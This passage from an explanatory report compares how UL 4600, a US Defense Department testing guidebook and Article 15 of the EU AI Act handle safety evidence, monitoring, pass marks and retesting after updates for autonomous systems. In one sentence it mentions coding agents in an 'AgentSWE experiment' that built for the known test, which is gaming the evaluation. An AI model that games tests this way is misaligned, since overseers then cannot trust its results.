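UL 4600, a standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision, requires a safety case that covers the vehicle and all the support that contributes to its safety, which would include remote staff. Underwriters Laboratories (2020) states that the standard, which it developed with Koopman, sets no pass/fail criteria for safety and no acceptable level of risk. According to UL's published scope, assessors concentrate on whether the safety case is reasonably complete and well formed.

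To help with completeness, the standard includes a very long list of things to consider. Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* mentions lightning striking a moving vehicle and black tyre treads lying on a freshly paved black road. Koopman calls these "Did you think of that?" items. They help developers who missed something, but the people who wrote the list also miss things, so it can't be complete.

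UL 4600 requires monitoring after release. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) explain in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* that developers must track indicators that show whether the safety case is still valid, and act when they find a violation.

Koopman describes a safety case that allows for a given type of incident once in 100 million kilometres, so a single incident doesn't always violate it. When one happens, engineers have to work out whether it is the one they allowed for or part of a trend. If the claimed rate is true, a fleet that has driven only 10 million kilometres has about a 10% chance of having had at least one incident, so one incident is a reason to investigate but weak evidence against the claim. The chance of two or more is about 0.5%, so a second would be strong evidence that the claim is false.

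Incidents this rare can take years to reveal a problem. A hundred cars that each drive 200 kilometres a day would need nearly 14 years to cover 100 million kilometres. Developers can get an earlier warning by tracking more frequent events. If the safety case assumes one late detection of a pedestrian every 10,000 kilometres, this fleet should have about two a day. Ten in one day would mean the assumption is probably wrong, even if nobody has been hurt.

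Developers can only attach an indicator to an assumption they have written down. The warehouse designers took it for granted that every line on the floor was meant for their robots, so they probably wouldn't have listed it as a claim. General measures, such as counts of near misses and emergency stops, would still rise when the robots met the forklifts, but engineers would have to find out why.

*Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* explains that the nonprofit Underwriters Laboratories created UL 4600, while a separate for-profit company called UL assesses products. TRL's *In use monitoring of AVs Safety Monitoring Framework*, a proposal for Britain, would require manufacturers to tell the regulator immediately if an event showed that a safety case no longer held, and to report other monitoring data at regular intervals.

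### Testing military systems during development

The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) advises government teams that test systems still in development. It warns that a small change in input can cause a large change in a machine-learning model's output, so good results at two test points don't guarantee a good result between them. For example, a drone that recognises a truck at noon and at dusk might miss it at four in the afternoon.

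The guidebook therefore recommends measuring average and worst-case performance separately. Testers can estimate the average from a planned sample of conditions. To find the worst case, they should use each result to choose the next test, much as adaptive stress testing does. They also need to choose how unfamiliar the test data should be. A good score on data too similar to the training data is poor evidence about new conditions, but if the data are too different, the model may fail without the testers learning much.

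Emergent behaviour is behaviour that people can't readily predict from a system's parts. For example, two drones that each avoid collisions well might keep swerving out of each other's way and never reach their target. The Department of Defense recommends setting aside resources for free-play testing, where such behaviour can arise from any of the people or machines involved, and for investigating any that appears. It acknowledges that there is no ready-made measure of it.

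Before military users try the system in realistic conditions, reviewers are likely to ask whether emergent behaviour has occurred, where and why. If the behaviour was harmful or nobody could explain it, the team must describe in detail how it will prevent the behaviour from recurring, and how it will promptly detect and stop it if it does recur.

Some systems include a monitor that switches from the main model to a simpler, more dependable one when the main model seems unreliable. The guidebook says testers should check that the monitor detects problems in real time, that the switch is fast enough and that the backup can do the job when it is needed. If the backup is a person, testers should also check for fatigue and slow responses. A system that passes these checks has some protection against unlisted events, if the monitor detects them.

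The guidebook sets no general pass mark, because acceptable errors depend on the mission. Government testers, safety authorities and the officials who approve each stage of a programme judge the evidence. Autonomous weapons need extra reviews before formal development and before use. When the guidebook came out, the military had not yet published procedures for approving machine-learning models, so much still depended on those officials' judgement.

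### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act legally requires systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants, to be resilient. *Article 15*, as published by the European Commission, requires these systems to have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their lifecycle. They must also be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" in the system or its surroundings, particularly those arising from interaction with people or other systems. Developers may achieve robustness through redundancy, including "backup or fail-safe plans".

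Article 15 gives no figure for "appropriate" or "as resilient as possible", though developers must declare how accurate a system is and how they measured this. European technical standards will supply much of the detail. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the law will treat a developer who complies with these standards as meeting the corresponding requirements.

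*Article 15*, a compliance checklist from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, gives examples of suitable evidence, including a record of the system's error rates and limits, and reports of robustness tests under difficult or imperfect conditions. But each item is answered yes or no, so a yes shows that somebody ran a test without showing how hard it was or how well the system did.

For most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, including hiring, developers assess their own systems. Outside bodies assess some biometric systems and many products, and national authorities can investigate later.

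None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards were late. Article 15 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products under Annex I, such as medical devices. The amendment also moved machinery, probably including the warehouse robot, to a group of products that the Act leaves mainly to their own safety laws. Road vehicles were already in that group, so Article 15 doesn't directly govern driverless cars.

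Systems already on the market by the relevant date have to comply only if their designs change significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their designs change. A company could therefore keep selling an old design to other customers without ever meeting Article 15. A major repair might bring that design under the rules, which gives some developers a reason to put off repairs.

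### Pass marks or a duty to respond

None of these four documents contains one pass mark for every system.

| | Evidence that would satisfy it | Who sets any number | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Safe behaviour in known scenarios, and a low enough chance of unknown hazards | The developer | The developer, or an outside assessor if someone requires it |
| UL 4600 | A complete, well-formed safety case, with monitoring | The developer, in its claims | Assessors |
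| Defense Department guidebook | Average and worst-case results, and controls on emergent behaviour | Each military programme | Government testers and officials |
| Article 15 | Records and tests that show appropriate robustness | Possibly the technical standards | Usually the developer, sometimes an outside body |

A regulator could instead require every driverless car to stop for a dummy pedestrian in, say, 99 out of 100 trials. Every company would have to take the same test before putting its cars on public roads, and outsiders could check the result without relying on the company's own argument. These are strong reasons to set a pass mark for common, well-understood hazards.

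But developers tend to build for the test they know, as the coding agents did in the AgentSWE experiment. The measure can also be wrong. In a Department of Defense example, if the contract for a chemical attack detector rewards only a high detection rate, the trained detector may give so many false alarms that soldiers can't use it.

Monitoring can pick up events that no test writer thought of, and it leaves developers free to change their methods. Koopman told Underwriters Laboratories that safety cases offer this flexibility while the technology is changing quickly. But people may get hurt before anyone responds. The company also holds most of the data and has a reason to interpret poor results favorably.

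Monitoring suits unexpected events better than pass marks do, because nobody can write a pass mark for an event that isn't on any list. It works best when the company and regulator agree beforehand on a threshold and on what happens when the system crosses it. For example, they might agree that the company will halve its fleet if cars wait more than five minutes for remote help. Without such an agreement, the company can argue after each incident that the threshold should have been higher.

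### When an update cancels old results

Both approaches are harder when the system changes, whether engineers update it or it learns on its own. The Department of Defense concludes that "fixed test configurations are a thing of the past". It gives no formula for when a test result stops being valid, and leaves officials to judge which revised models and new uses need new approval.

A safety case can help them decide, because it links each claim to its evidence. They can then ask which evidence a change has undermined. For the warehouse robots, the answers might look like this:

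| Change | What is now in doubt | What to run again |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers retrain the vision model | Everything that depends on the camera | Ordinary tests, a new search for worst cases, and checks of the monitor |
| Engineers change when robots ask for help | Whether robots stop in time, and how many calls they make | Tests of single robots and of the whole fleet |
| A supplier changes its stock database | How the robots handle wrong or missing data | Fault injection |
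| The company doubles the number of robots | Whether supervisors can answer in time | A drill in which many robots call at once |
| Forklifts start using the floor | Every result from a floor without them | Tests with forklifts, starting at low speed |

The last two changes don't involve the robots' software at all, so a company that retests only after software updates would miss them.

Retraining is the hardest case because it can change a model's behaviour on any input. Engineers should replay old failures to check that they haven't come back, but the new model may fail on different inputs. For systems that keep learning, the guidebook requires repeat tests to cover worst-case as well as average performance.

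Each update also restarts the count of test results. With weekly updates, a developer who wants to show fewer than one serious failure in 10,000 tasks needs 30,000 clean tasks every week. If the developer can run only 3,000, the new version's results alone support only a limit of one in 1,000. Older results can strengthen the claim only if the developer has good reason to think the update did not change the relevant behaviour. Likewise, Waymo's crash record covers many software versions, so it is better evidence of how well the company manages updates than of how safe last week's version is.

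A system that learns continuously becomes a new version each time it learns. The simplest solution is to let a copy learn separately, test it, and release it as an ordinary update. The system then adapts more slowly, which may matter if its surroundings change quickly. If it has to learn during use, the Department of Defense recommends comparing recent inputs with the training data and setting performance thresholds that trigger intervention.

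Article 15 of the European Commission's text requires developers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that a system learns from its own biased output. Suppose a hiring program rejects everyone without a degree and then learns only from the people the company hired. It never receives evidence that the rejected applicants could have done the job, so each round of learning seems to confirm the rule.

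Article 43 of the Act also allows some learning without a new assessment, if the developer planned the changes and documented them in the original assessment. A substantial change outside that plan requires a new assessment. This rule is sensible for learning that stays within expected limits, but someone has to notice when a system goes beyond them. For that reason, the Department of Defense recommends keeping test teams and equipment in place after a system enters service, and saving the test data from its whole development.
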